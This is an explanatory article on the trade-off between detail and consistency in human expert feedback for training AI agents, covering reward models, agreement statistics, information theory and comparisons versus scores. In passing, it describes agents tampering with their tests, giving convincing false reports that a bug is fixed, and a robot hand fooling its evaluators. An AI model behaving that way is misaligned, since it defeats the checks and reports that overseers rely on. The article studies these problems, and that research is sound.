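# Precision versus reliability in human expert feedback for training AI agents

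## What do precision and reliability mean in expert feedback?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps: it reads files, runs commands and chooses its next action from the results. Developers train agents partly on the judgements of human experts, who look at an agent's work and say how good it is. Experts can do this in more or less detail. A programmer may call a piece of work good or bad, give it a score, or point to the exact place where it went wrong. The detailed judgement can teach an agent more, but only if the programmer would give it again next week and a colleague would give it too, and often they would not. *Precision* here means how much detail the expert has to give, and *reliability* means how far judgements repeat. (Statisticians also use "precision" for low variance. That is close to what reliability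 means here, so the word does not carry that sense in what follows.)

Suppose a coding agent has spent 150 steps trying and failing to fix a bug in a large program. The full record of what it did is its *trajectory*. An experienced engineer reads the trajectory, and the people training the agent could ask her any of five questions.

| Question | What she judges | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attempt succeed? | the whole attempt | 2 |
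| Was it better than this other attempt? | two whole attempts | 2, or 3 with ties |
| How good was it, out of ten? | the whole attempt | 10 |
| Did it meet each of these ten criteria? | one criterion at a time | 2 per criterion |
| Which step caused the failure? | single steps | 150 |

Researchers already use such questions. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, ten graduate students in AI marked every criterion as pass or fail. When an attempt had failed, they also marked the step at the root of the failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators identified both the root step and the role responsible for it.

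The success verdict and the score out of ten both apply to the whole attempt and differ only in how many answers the engineer can choose from, which is the *resolution* of the judgement. Each of the ten criteria takes a yes or no, as the success verdict does, but applies to just one aspect of the attempt. The part she judges is the *unit of judgement*. Developers can make the unit finer while they lower the resolution. If they replace the score with the ten criteria, the engineer never has to choose between a 6 and a 7, yet her ten answers can form 1,024 patterns, compared with the score's ten values. Naming the step that caused the failure is demanding in both respects, because the unit is a single step and there are 150 answers to choose from.

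Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) made much the same distinction in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, after surveying 141 papers. Their nine dimensions of feedback include "temporal granularity", which runs from a single state to an agent's entire behaviour, and "choice set size", which runs from two answers to infinitely many. They also point out that tasks with an objective check suit automatic validation, and that human feedback may then be more useful on the intermediate steps. This applies to coding, where tests can often answer the first question in the table without an engineer.

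### How a judgement becomes a reward

Agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a number called the reward and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. The engineer could supply the reward herself, for example by giving 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or by dividing her score by ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why this is usually impractical. A person would have to reward the agent at least once per attempt, training would stall until she did, and people find it hard to give numerical rewards consistently.

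Developers therefore tend to put a second model between the human judges and the agent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers collect human judgements on a sample of the agent's work, fit a *reward model* that imitates those judgements, and then train the agent to score well with the reward model. A few thousand judgements can then stand in for millions, but any flaw in them can affect every attempt that the reward model scores.

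What the reward model takes from a judgement depends on the form of the judgement. For comparisons the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the total reward that the reward model gives to attempt A, and R(B) the total for attempt B. The probability that the expert prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

When two attempts have equal totals, the probability that the expert chooses attempt A is one half. A lead of 1 for A raises it to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log P over all the pairs. If she chose A, the loss is 0.31 if the model gave that choice a probability of 0.73, and 1.31 if it gave a probability of 0.27. The formula assumes some inconsistency, since it gives a fairly high probability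 to an expert picking the worse of two close attempts. It also depends only on the difference between totals, so adding 100 to every total doesn't change the probabilities.

For ratings, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used the squared error between the rating and the model's prediction. In slightly simplified notation, with v for the expert's rating of attempt i among n attempts, the loss is

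$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i - R(i)\right)^2$$

If an engineer rates an attempt 6, a prediction of 4 adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, and a prediction of 5 adds 1. If one engineer rates an attempt 5 and another rates it 7, predicting the average, 6, gives the smallest loss. Squared error also treats the gap between 3 and 4 as equal to the gap between 8 and 9, which may not be how anyone uses the scale. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) avoids that assumption by using only the order of the ratings. It outperformed an earlier rating-based method in a study with human participants, even though their ratings varied a good deal.

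In both formulas, R is a sum over the steps of the attempt, while the expert's label covers the attempt as a whole. If the expert labels a 150-step attempt a failure, the label doesn't identify which steps caused it. Finding those steps is the problem of *credit assignment*, and solving it with only whole-attempt labels takes many other labelled trajectories. One correct label on the step that went wrong would solve it immediately for this trajectory. This is the main advantage of having experts judge smaller units, but it depends on their labels being correct.

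### Measuring whether judgements repeat

To find out whether a judgement repeats, the same engineer can judge the same trajectory again some weeks later, or a second engineer can judge it independently. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), a guide for medical researchers, calls these intra-observer and inter-observer studies. The two kinds of study can give different results, because two people may each be perfectly consistent and still hold different standards. In the guide's hypothetical example, five obstetricians read the same 20 traces of fetal heart rate. Two of them called 6 traces abnormal, and another called 12 abnormal.

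The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two judgements coincide. It flatters questions with few answers, because people who guess will often coincide on those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two engineers judge 100 attempts twice over, once for success and once with a score out of ten, and agree on exactly 60 attempts each time. Suppose also that they use all the available answers equally often. By guessing they would agree on 50 of the success verdicts but on only 10 of the scores. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20 for the success verdicts and (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.56 for the scores. On raw agreement the two questions look equally reliable, while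 on kappa the finer one is well ahead.

Percent agreement is also inflated when one of the answers is rare. Two of the obstetricians agreed on 17 of the 20 traces, or 85%. Given how often each of them said "abnormal", chance alone would have produced 52% agreement, so kappa is 0.69. The effect can be stronger when people judge agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, second annotators independently judged whether attempts by three agents had fully succeeded. For one agent, the two sets of verdicts agreed on 97.7% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.88. For another, they agreed on 98.6%, yet kappa was slightly lower, at 0.86. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 81% for the first agent and about 90% for the second, so nearly all of the second agent's attempts must have received the same verdict.

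Casper and colleagues report that in three influential language model projects from 2020 to 2022, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. If annotators were choosing between two responses and preferences were evenly split, the corresponding kappas are only 0.26 to 0.54.

Kappa in this basic form has a weakness with scores, since it counts a 6 against a 7 as a full disagreement, no different from a 1 against a 10. Krippendorff's alpha gets around this with a measure of distance. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give it as

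$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. For answers without an order, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, the disagreement is the squared difference, so that a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 9 counts as 49. Alpha works for any number of judges and copes with missing answers. By convention, 0.80 or more is satisfactory, and anything below 0.67 is poor.

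The choice of distance can affect alpha more than anything the experts do. Suppose two engineers' scores spread evenly over the ten-point scale and always differ by exactly one point. Alpha is about 0.94, which is excellent, if it uses squared differences, but about −0.11, which is worse than chance, if every mismatch counts the same. Both figures are correct. The first is more relevant to a reward model fitted by squared error, which loses little from a one-point slip. But a researcher who tests fine scales by exact matches is almost guaranteed to find them unreliable.

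### Noise, bias and validity

Suppose the engineer scores the same attempt 5 on Monday and 7 on Thursday. If such differences have no pattern, they are *noise*, which averaging reduces. If single scores have a standard deviation of two points, the average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of one point, and the average of sixteen has a standard deviation of half a point.

*Bias* is error in a constant direction. One harsh engineer has a limited effect on a mixed panel's average, but a bias that the whole panel shares stays in the average however many people join. Casper and colleagues warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. For instance, annotators asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or empty answers. Agreement measures are of little help in detecting shared bias. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater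 agreement in radiological studies* lists as a drawback of alpha and the kappa measures that they do not distinguish systematic bias from random error. A bias that all the judges share can even raise the coefficient. Repeated judgements expose noise, but detecting a shared bias requires an outside reference to compare them with.

*Validity* is the match between a judgement and what it is meant to measure. Feedback can be highly reliable without being valid, as in an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on screen. More annotators watching the same renderings would presumably have agreed with the first ones, producing a high kappa.

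Experts can also disagree without either making an error. One engineer may value speed and another readable code, and each may apply her standard faithfully. Standard methods treat this difference as noise, and the resulting average may suit neither engineer.

### The trade-off in the literature

Several surveys describe a version of the trade-off, but not all describe the same one. Casper and colleagues write of "a tradeoff between the richness and efficiency of feedback types" and class it as a fundamental limit of the method. They argue that comparisons are easy to give but carry no precise information about how strong a preference is. In their example, an evaluator always values option A at 1. She values option B at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the other 60% because she overlooks its merits. She will prefer A in most comparisons, although B is worth 4 on average. Scores would reveal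 B's higher average, but they take more mental effort, people calibrate them poorly, and they are more prone to inconsistency between annotators.

Kaufmann and colleagues compare coarse and fine units of judgement. A coarse unit gives the human more context and covers more behaviour per label, but creates the credit-assignment problem. A fine unit is much easier to learn from but "often impractical or tedious for humans to provide". In the 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues list "precision" (in the statistical sense of low variance) and "informativeness" as separate qualities of feedback. They suggest that a smaller set of choices might make feedback more consistent, and that comparisons might therefore vary less than scores.

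Much of this concerns cost. Tedium and effort are reasons to pay experts for more hours, but a patient expert with enough time might still give the same fine judgements when asked again. The claim that finer judgements are *less reliable* is narrower, and in these surveys it is partly an expectation. Metz and colleagues qualify it with "might".

The trade-off between precision and reliability is an empirical claim, not a law, though a small part of it follows from arithmetic. If an analyst merges the scores 1 to 5 into "bad" and 6 to 10 into "good", raw agreement cannot fall, because two engineers who gave the same score still agree and some who gave different scores now agree as well. Agreement corrected for chance can fall. Changing the unit of judgement does not guarantee higher or lower agreement, and the evidence is mixed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026),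 an automatic verifier matched human labels less well on an agent's process than on its outcome, which fits the trade-off.

Rating smaller units of text can raise experts' agreement on one criterion and lower it on another. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' medical questions, with three physicians per answer. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, on the same five-level scale, so that only the unit changed. (The researchers later merged the five levels into three because the finer distinctions had added variability and nothing of value.) Chance-corrected agreement on whether the content was correct rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, but agreement on whether it was relevant to the question fell from 0.71 to about 0.3.

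The first of these figures calls for some caution because the study's version of kappa sets chance agreement by the number of possible answers alone. It therefore runs high when one answer dominates, as "correct" probably does for single sentences in a competent medical answer. Still, the researchers' explanation is plausible. A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but its relevance depends on the surrounding text. The engineer may likewise find it easy to say whether step 40 deleted the wrong file, but much harder to say whether it was worth trying, since that depends on the other 149 steps.

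## How much does an unreliable judgement teach?

Agreement figures measure how often judgements repeat, not how much a learner gains from each one. A coarse verdict that usually repeats may teach less than a detailed score that often doesn't. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures both in the same unit, the bit.

### Entropy and mutual information

Before the engineer gives her verdict, the developer is uncertain about the attempt, and *entropy* measures how uncertain. If X stands for the true answer and p(x) for the probability that it is x, the entropy is

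$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. A question with five equally likely levels has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Asking which of the 150 steps caused the failed attempt has 7.23 bits, if each step is equally likely to be the cause. Entropy is lower when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine attempts in ten fail, the result of an attempt has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because "failure" is usually a correct guess.

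Let Y be the engineer's answer, which may be wrong. The *mutual information* between X and Y is the amount by which her answer reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about the truth that remains after the developer hears her answer. The second form gives the same number and is often easier to calculate. It subtracts H(Y | X), the variety that comes from her errors, from the total variety in her answers.

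A two-way answer that is right 99% of the time carries less than 0.99 bits of information. Claude Shannon explained why in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), using the example of a line that transmits zeros and ones and corrupts one symbol in 100. The line carries 0.919 bits per symbol, because the recipient doesn't know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the output is no better than a coin flip, the line carries no information, even though half of the symbols still arrive correctly.

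### Three judgements compared

In the next three cases all the true answers are equally likely.

Suppose first that the engineer gives a two-way verdict that is right 90% of the time. This model is called a binary symmetric channel, and MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces it with a disk drive that sometimes flips a bit. Her verdicts split evenly, so H(Y) is 1 bit. For someone who knew the truth, the uncertainty about her verdict would be

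$$H(Y \mid X) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

The verdict therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits.

Now suppose she grades attempts on five levels and is right only 60% of the time, with each of the four wrong levels receiving 10%. H(Y) is 2.322 bits, and

$$H(Y \mid X) = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 4 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.442 + 1.329 = 1.771$$

The grade carries 0.55 bits, slightly more than the verdict, although it is wrong four times as often.

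In the third case she is again right 60% of the time, but her errors are always off by just one level. On the three middle levels the errors split evenly, 20% to each side, so H(Y | X = x) is 0.442 + 0.929 = 1.371. On the two end levels all 40% goes to the only neighbour, which gives 0.971. The average over the five levels, H(Y | X), is 1.211. Her grades are no longer evenly spread, since levels 2 and 4 each receive 24%, level 3 receives 20% and the ends 16% each, so H(Y) is 2.299. The difference between H(Y) and H(Y | X) is 1.09 bits.

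She is right exactly as often as in the second case, but each grade now carries twice as much information because it rules out the distant levels. The kind of error therefore matters as well as its rate. Each grade also carries more information than a perfect two-way verdict, which carries only 1 bit.

The contrast can be greater when there are more answers to choose from. Suppose the engineer has to say which of 150 steps caused the failure, and is right 40% of the time. If her errors are spread evenly over the other 149 steps, her answer carries 1.9 bits. If they always fall on the step just before or just after the right one, it carries about 5.7 bits.

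How often human errors stay this close to the right answer has to be measured, and *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) gives a small example. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven plot functions, then repeated the task twice, at intervals of between five weeks and ten months. The labels agreed poorly across runs, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. But in two of the myths, the reader started the same function one piece of text earlier or later than in another run about twice as often as expected by chance. The study had only one reader, who had also devised the seven functions, and nobody knows the right answers. Still, it is an example of labels that look almost random by kappa but have in fact shifted by one place.

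Assuming that the answers are equally likely overstates how much the engineer's verdict teaches when one answer is more common. If nine attempts in ten fail, her 90% accurate verdict carries only 0.21 bits. A colleague who called every attempt a failure would also be right 90% of the time but would convey no information.

### Can asking for detail do harm?

Suppose the developer calculates something, Z, from the engineer's answer Y without going back to the attempt. The *data-processing inequality* states that

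$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No calculation on her answer can add information about the truth. If the developer merges her five grades into "good" (4 and 5) and "bad" (1 to 3), the information falls from 1.09 bits to 0.68 in the third case and from 0.55 to 0.19 in the second. Yet merging makes the judgements look more reliable. In the third case, two equally skilled engineers grading independently would agree on 47% of attempts with five grades and 87% with two.

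*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) rejects the argument, as applied to scores and comparisons, that asking an expert for more detail can never do harm because the detail can always be thrown away. The inequality seems to support this argument. By this reasoning, a developer would ask for a score out of ten and merge the scores afterwards if they turned out to be too noisy.

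The argument assumes that the question does not change how people judge. The engineer must form the same impression of an attempt whether she is asked for a score or a plain verdict, so that "good" is her score with the detail removed. Shah and colleagues argue that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. In their experiments, which the next section describes, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from scores. Having to choose between a 6 and a 7 may also lead the engineer to weigh things that she would rightly ignore in a plain verdict.

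The argument has a second, smaller gap. The inequality is about what an ideal learner could extract, but a reward model that treats every noisy score as exact might do better with merged scores. That would be a reason to change how the model learns rather than what the expert reports.

### The break-even rule

A coarser question is worth asking only if it makes people consistent enough to make up for the lost detail. When the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), we can calculate exactly how much more consistent they must be.

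Let θ be the true quality of an attempt. When the developer asks for a score, the engineer reports θ plus noise with standard deviation s_fine. When he asks whether the attempt is good, she forms an impression, θ plus noise with standard deviation s_coarse, and says yes if the impression exceeds a threshold. The *Fisher information* I of a judgement measures how much it helps in estimating θ. With n judgements, the variance of the best estimate is roughly 1/(nI). For the score, I = 1/s_fine².

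For the two-way answer, it is the squared rate at which the probability of a yes changes with θ, divided by the variance of the answer. If the threshold lies exactly at θ, she says yes half the time and the variance is 1/4. The probability of a yes changes at the rate 1/(s_coarse √(2π)), the height of the bell curve at its centre. So

$$\text{information} = \frac{1/(2\pi s_{\text{coarse}}^2)}{1/4} = \frac{2}{\pi s_{\text{coarse}}^2} \approx \frac{0.64}{s_{\text{coarse}}^2}$$

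With equal noise, a two-way answer keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a score, so 157 two-way answers are as informative as 100 scores. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no other one-bit message about a Gaussian observation can do better.

The coarse question wins, judgement for judgement, when 2/(π s_coarse²) is greater than 1/s_fine², and therefore when

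$$s_{\text{coarse}} < \sqrt{2/\pi}\; s_{\text{fine}} \approx 0.80\, s_{\text{fine}}$$

Suppose the engineer's scores have a standard deviation of two points. Her verdict then teaches more than a score only if the impression behind it has a standard deviation below 1.6 points. Changing the question could plausibly bring about this moderate improvement. But if her noise is the same for both questions, the verdict always teaches less, as the data-processing inequality requires.

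All of this holds only when the threshold is close to the true quality. When the threshold is further away, nearly every answer is the same, so the two-way question provides much less information. The figures below follow from the general formula in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019).

| Distance from true quality to threshold (in standard deviations of the coarse judgement) | Information kept at equal noise | The coarse question wins if its noise is below |
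|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 80% of the fine question's |
| 1 | 44% | 66% of the fine question's |
| 2 | 13% | 36% of the fine question's |

A developer whose agent fails badly at almost every attempt therefore learns little by asking whether each attempt was good enough to use. He would learn more by asking whether it met a lower standard. For the problem of estimating a single quantity from many noisy observations, Kipnis and Duchi prove that adjusting the threshold once, after a first batch of answers, is enough to reach the best error rate available to any one-bit scheme. An agent's attempts differ in quality, so no single threshold suits all of them, but comparing two attempts of similar quality has much the same effect as a well-placed threshold.

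Experts cost money by the hour, so the developer may care more about information per hour than per judgement. If a score takes time t_fine and a verdict takes t_coarse, the rule becomes

$$s_{\text{coarse}} < 0.80\,\sqrt{t_{\text{fine}}/t_{\text{coarse}}}\; s_{\text{fine}}$$

When scores take four times as long, the limit doubles to 1.6, and the verdict can be the better choice even if it is noisier than the score. The difference in time can be large for quick tasks. Shah and colleagues gave online workers seven tasks, such as guessing ages from photographs or distances between cities, and asked some workers for numbers and others for comparisons. The median worker finished the comparison version in 27% to 73% less time. Each comparison covered two items, so the saving per answer was smaller.

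For agents with long trajectories, the correction is probably slight. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to read 150 steps, and then ten seconds to give a verdict or a minute to give a score, the limit moves from 0.80 to 0.81. Once she has done the reading, a score takes almost no extra time, so the only remaining argument against asking for one is that scoring may make her less consistent.

Locating the failed step may take the expert longer, because she may have to read more closely. If it doubled her time to 40 minutes, the answer worth 5.7 bits would still yield 8.5 bits an hour, compared with 1.6 for the 90% accurate verdict. Even if her errors were scattered evenly over the trajectory, her answer would yield 2.9 bits an hour.

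### Estimating accuracy from repeat agreement

These calculations need to know how accurate or noisy the expert is, and for much of the work that agents do there is no answer key. For two-way answers, repeated judgements can fill the gap. Suppose two engineers are each right with probability p and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}\right)$$

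If the engineers agree on 82% of attempts, the square root is 0.8 and p is 90%. The equation has a second solution, 10%, because engineers who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. Choosing 90% assumes that they do better than chance. The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues reported for three language model projects would imply accuracies of 75% to 87%. If either response was equally likely to be better, a comparison would then carry between 0.20 and 0.44 bits of information.

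The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Suppose half of the attempts are so clear that everyone judges them correctly, and the other half are so obscure that everyone guesses. Accuracy and agreement are then both 75%, but the formula would estimate accuracy at 85%.

Mistakes do more damage when engineers share them. Suppose one attempt in ten ends with a convincing but false report that the bug is gone, and every engineer believes it, while on the other nine each engineer is right 90% of the time. True accuracy drops from 90% to 81%. But agreement rises from 82% to 84%, because the engineers always agree on the attempts that fool them, and the accuracy estimated from that agreement rises to 91%. Such shared mistakes are plausible, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that people are more inclined to believe a statement made confidently,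 and language models write very confidently. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI systems, addresses the problem by allowing that any agreement could come from either a correct label or a shared bias.

Asking the same engineer twice does not avoid the difficulty, because she may remember her first answer and repeat its error. Radiologists have met this problem in experiments where they read the same images more than once. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites tests in which readers recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days. A gap of 50 days removed all conscious memory. Yet the median gap was 14 days among the reviewed experiments that were open to this bias and stated their interval. A coding trajectory with a peculiar bug may well be easier to remember than one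 scan among forty.

Agreement between people also varies with the timing of their judgements. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators who labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other had a kappa of 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, kappa was 33 points lower. The longer gaps came mostly from later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so carelessness may explain part of the fall. But 0.98 is so high for opinions about sentiment that it raises doubts about whether the labels were independent. Putting that figure into the formula would imply that the annotators hardly ever made a mistake.

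### What averaging can and cannot do

If errors are independent, more judges can make up for unreliable ones. Three engineers who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The majority is right 90% of the time. Five engineers would raise this to 94%.

Three verdicts on the same attempt give less information than three verdicts on different attempts. One verdict at 80% accuracy carries 0.28 bits, and verdicts on three different attempts carry 0.83 in total. The majority of three verdicts on one attempt carries 0.52, or 0.59 if the developer also records whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. A second opinion on the same attempt partly repeats the first, so when a reward model can learn from many noisy labels, new attempts often teach it more than repeated judgements of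 old ones. Repeats make more sense when each label has to be right, as in a test set, or when there are few attempts to judge.

With correlated errors the gains from averaging soon stop. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ with one another, the panel is worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, and however many join, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ. In the earlier example, averaging sixteen independent scores cut a standard deviation of two points to half a point. With a correlation of 0.25, the sixteen engineers are worth 3.4 independent ones and the standard deviation of their average is 1.1 points. An unlimited number would only reduce it to 1.

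*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were scored against the majority judgement of 100 human annotators. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. If their errors had been independent, the models' majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on one item in eleven.

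Human judges also share errors, though apparently fewer than AI judges do. Across three datasets, Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and the AI panel 2.2 to 2.5. These annotators judged everyday language. Engineers who learned from the same books and colleagues could share more errors, so a developer who pays for a panel of them could get fewer effective votes.

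Correlation between experts' errors also affects the choice between coarse and fine questions. Answers to a detailed question may be noisier, but a panel can average out the noise if the experts' errors are independent. If a coarse question leads all the experts to take the same shortcut, such as trusting the agent's final report, their answers will look very consistent, and a larger panel will not correct the shared error.

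### Which bits count

Mutual information always concerns some particular X, and the developer has to choose the right one. A score that perfectly reflects how neatly an agent formats its code may carry three bits about formatting and none about whether the bug is fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures the mutual information between the reward function that the designer truly wants and the one that the agent ends up with, so feedback counts only to the extent that it reveals what the designer wants. The paper also proves that a message can convey no more information than its length in bits. A thousand two-way verdicts therefore supply at most 1,000 bits about the true reward, or about 530 if the verdicts are 90% accurate.

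How much information an answer format keeps depends on what the developer wants to know. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), a work on physical measurement, contains the same 2/π calculation for a two-way reading of a Gaussian quantity, which keeps 64% of the information about the centre of the distribution but none about its width. Suppose one agent's attempts all deserve about 5 out of 10, while another's range from 1 to 9 with the same average. If the engineer calls everything above 5 "good", she approves about half of each agent's attempts, and her verdicts don't show the difference between them. That difference may be the most important fact about the agents for a developer who needs a dependable one.

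An answer also teaches the learner only what it did not already know. If automatic tests have shown that an attempt failed, a perfect verdict from the engineer adds nothing, but her opinion about which of the 150 steps caused the failure is as informative as it would have been without the tests. When tests are easy to run, detailed questions are therefore more useful, compared with asking for a verdict, than a simple count of bits per answer would suggest.

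Relevant bits also differ in value. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about what counts as correct. The choice can still correspond to a large difference in score. An engineer who picks the only run of the eight in which the agent did not learn to tamper with its tests supplies at most three bits, but those bits may be worth more to the developer than a thousand careful scores.

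## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the usual justification is that people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. But easier judgements are not necessarily more reliable. A comparison also gives less detail than a score, so by the break-even rule its noise must be at least 20% lower to compensate. Several experiments have collected both kinds of judgement on the same material, and their results don't all agree.

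### Seven tasks for crowd workers

Shah and colleagues ran their seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each and were randomly assigned to give either numbers or comparisons. In the distance task, for example, some workers estimated how far apart sixteen pairs of cities were, while others saw the same distances two at a time and picked the longer one. To compare the two formats, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and they counted a tie as half an error.

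| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
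| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The relevance and tagline tasks have no right answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed. If two workers each make independent mistakes 18% of the time, they disagree on about 29% of answers, so the error in these two rows looks too high compared with the others.

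Direct comparisons contained fewer errors than converted scores on all seven tasks, which is the evidence behind the researchers' objection to asking for scores and discarding the detail later. Workers who picked the longer of two distances were wrong 17% of the time. When workers estimated the distances and their estimates were converted into comparisons, the answers were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. Evidently, workers who compared directly were not just estimating each distance and checking which was larger, because then both methods would have been about equally accurate.

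*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested this formally on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the circles. It used 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted ones. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one found would have been 0.003.

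Workers who compared items gave half as many answers as those who scored them, so comparing saved time on fewer tasks than the table suggests. Per answer, comparing was much faster for distances (about 10 seconds versus 19) and spelling (36 versus 66). The two formats took about the same time on four other tasks, and comparing two taglines took longer than scoring one (50 seconds versus 34).

The size of the reduction in errors also varied. The noise reduction can be roughly estimated from the error rates by assuming that all pairs in a task differed by the same true amount and that the noise was Gaussian. On those assumptions, direct comparison cut the noise by 40% or more for circles, piano notes, spelling and distances, but by only 6% to 15% for ages, relevance and taglines. Only the first four tasks therefore clear the 20% needed under the break-even rule. Both tasks that asked for an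 opinion fall short, and judging an agent's work is probably more like rating a tagline than guessing a distance in miles.

### What theory can settle

Shah and colleagues also asked which format gives better estimates when a developer pools many judgements. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the quality of d attempts from n judgements. Attempt j has true quality w_j. The qualities average zero, and all lie within B of zero. A score for attempt j is w_j plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. When an expert compares attempts j and k, she perceives the difference w_j − w_k plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_o, and chooses j if the result is positive. This is Thurstone's 1927 model, which closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model but assumes Gaussian noise.

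The theorem concerns the *minimax risk*, M. This is the expected squared error, summed over all the attempts, that the best method of estimation achieves when the true qualities are the least favourable ones. If the scores cover all attempts equally, and n is large, the risk per attempt is

$$\frac{M_{\text{scores}}}{d} = \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

Each attempt gets n/d scores, and this is simply the variance of their average. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally, then

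$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \frac{M_{\text{comparisons}}}{d} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

$$\kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than x. Two attempts can differ by at most 2B, so κ is the probability that the expert gets the easiest possible pair right, multiplied by the probability that she gets it wrong.

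In both formats, the error depends on d and n through d/n. Comparisons therefore don't fall further behind scores as the number of attempts grows, even though each comparison has only two possible answers. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later version of the theory, that the choice of format depends on the noise in each judgement, not on the number of judgements or items.

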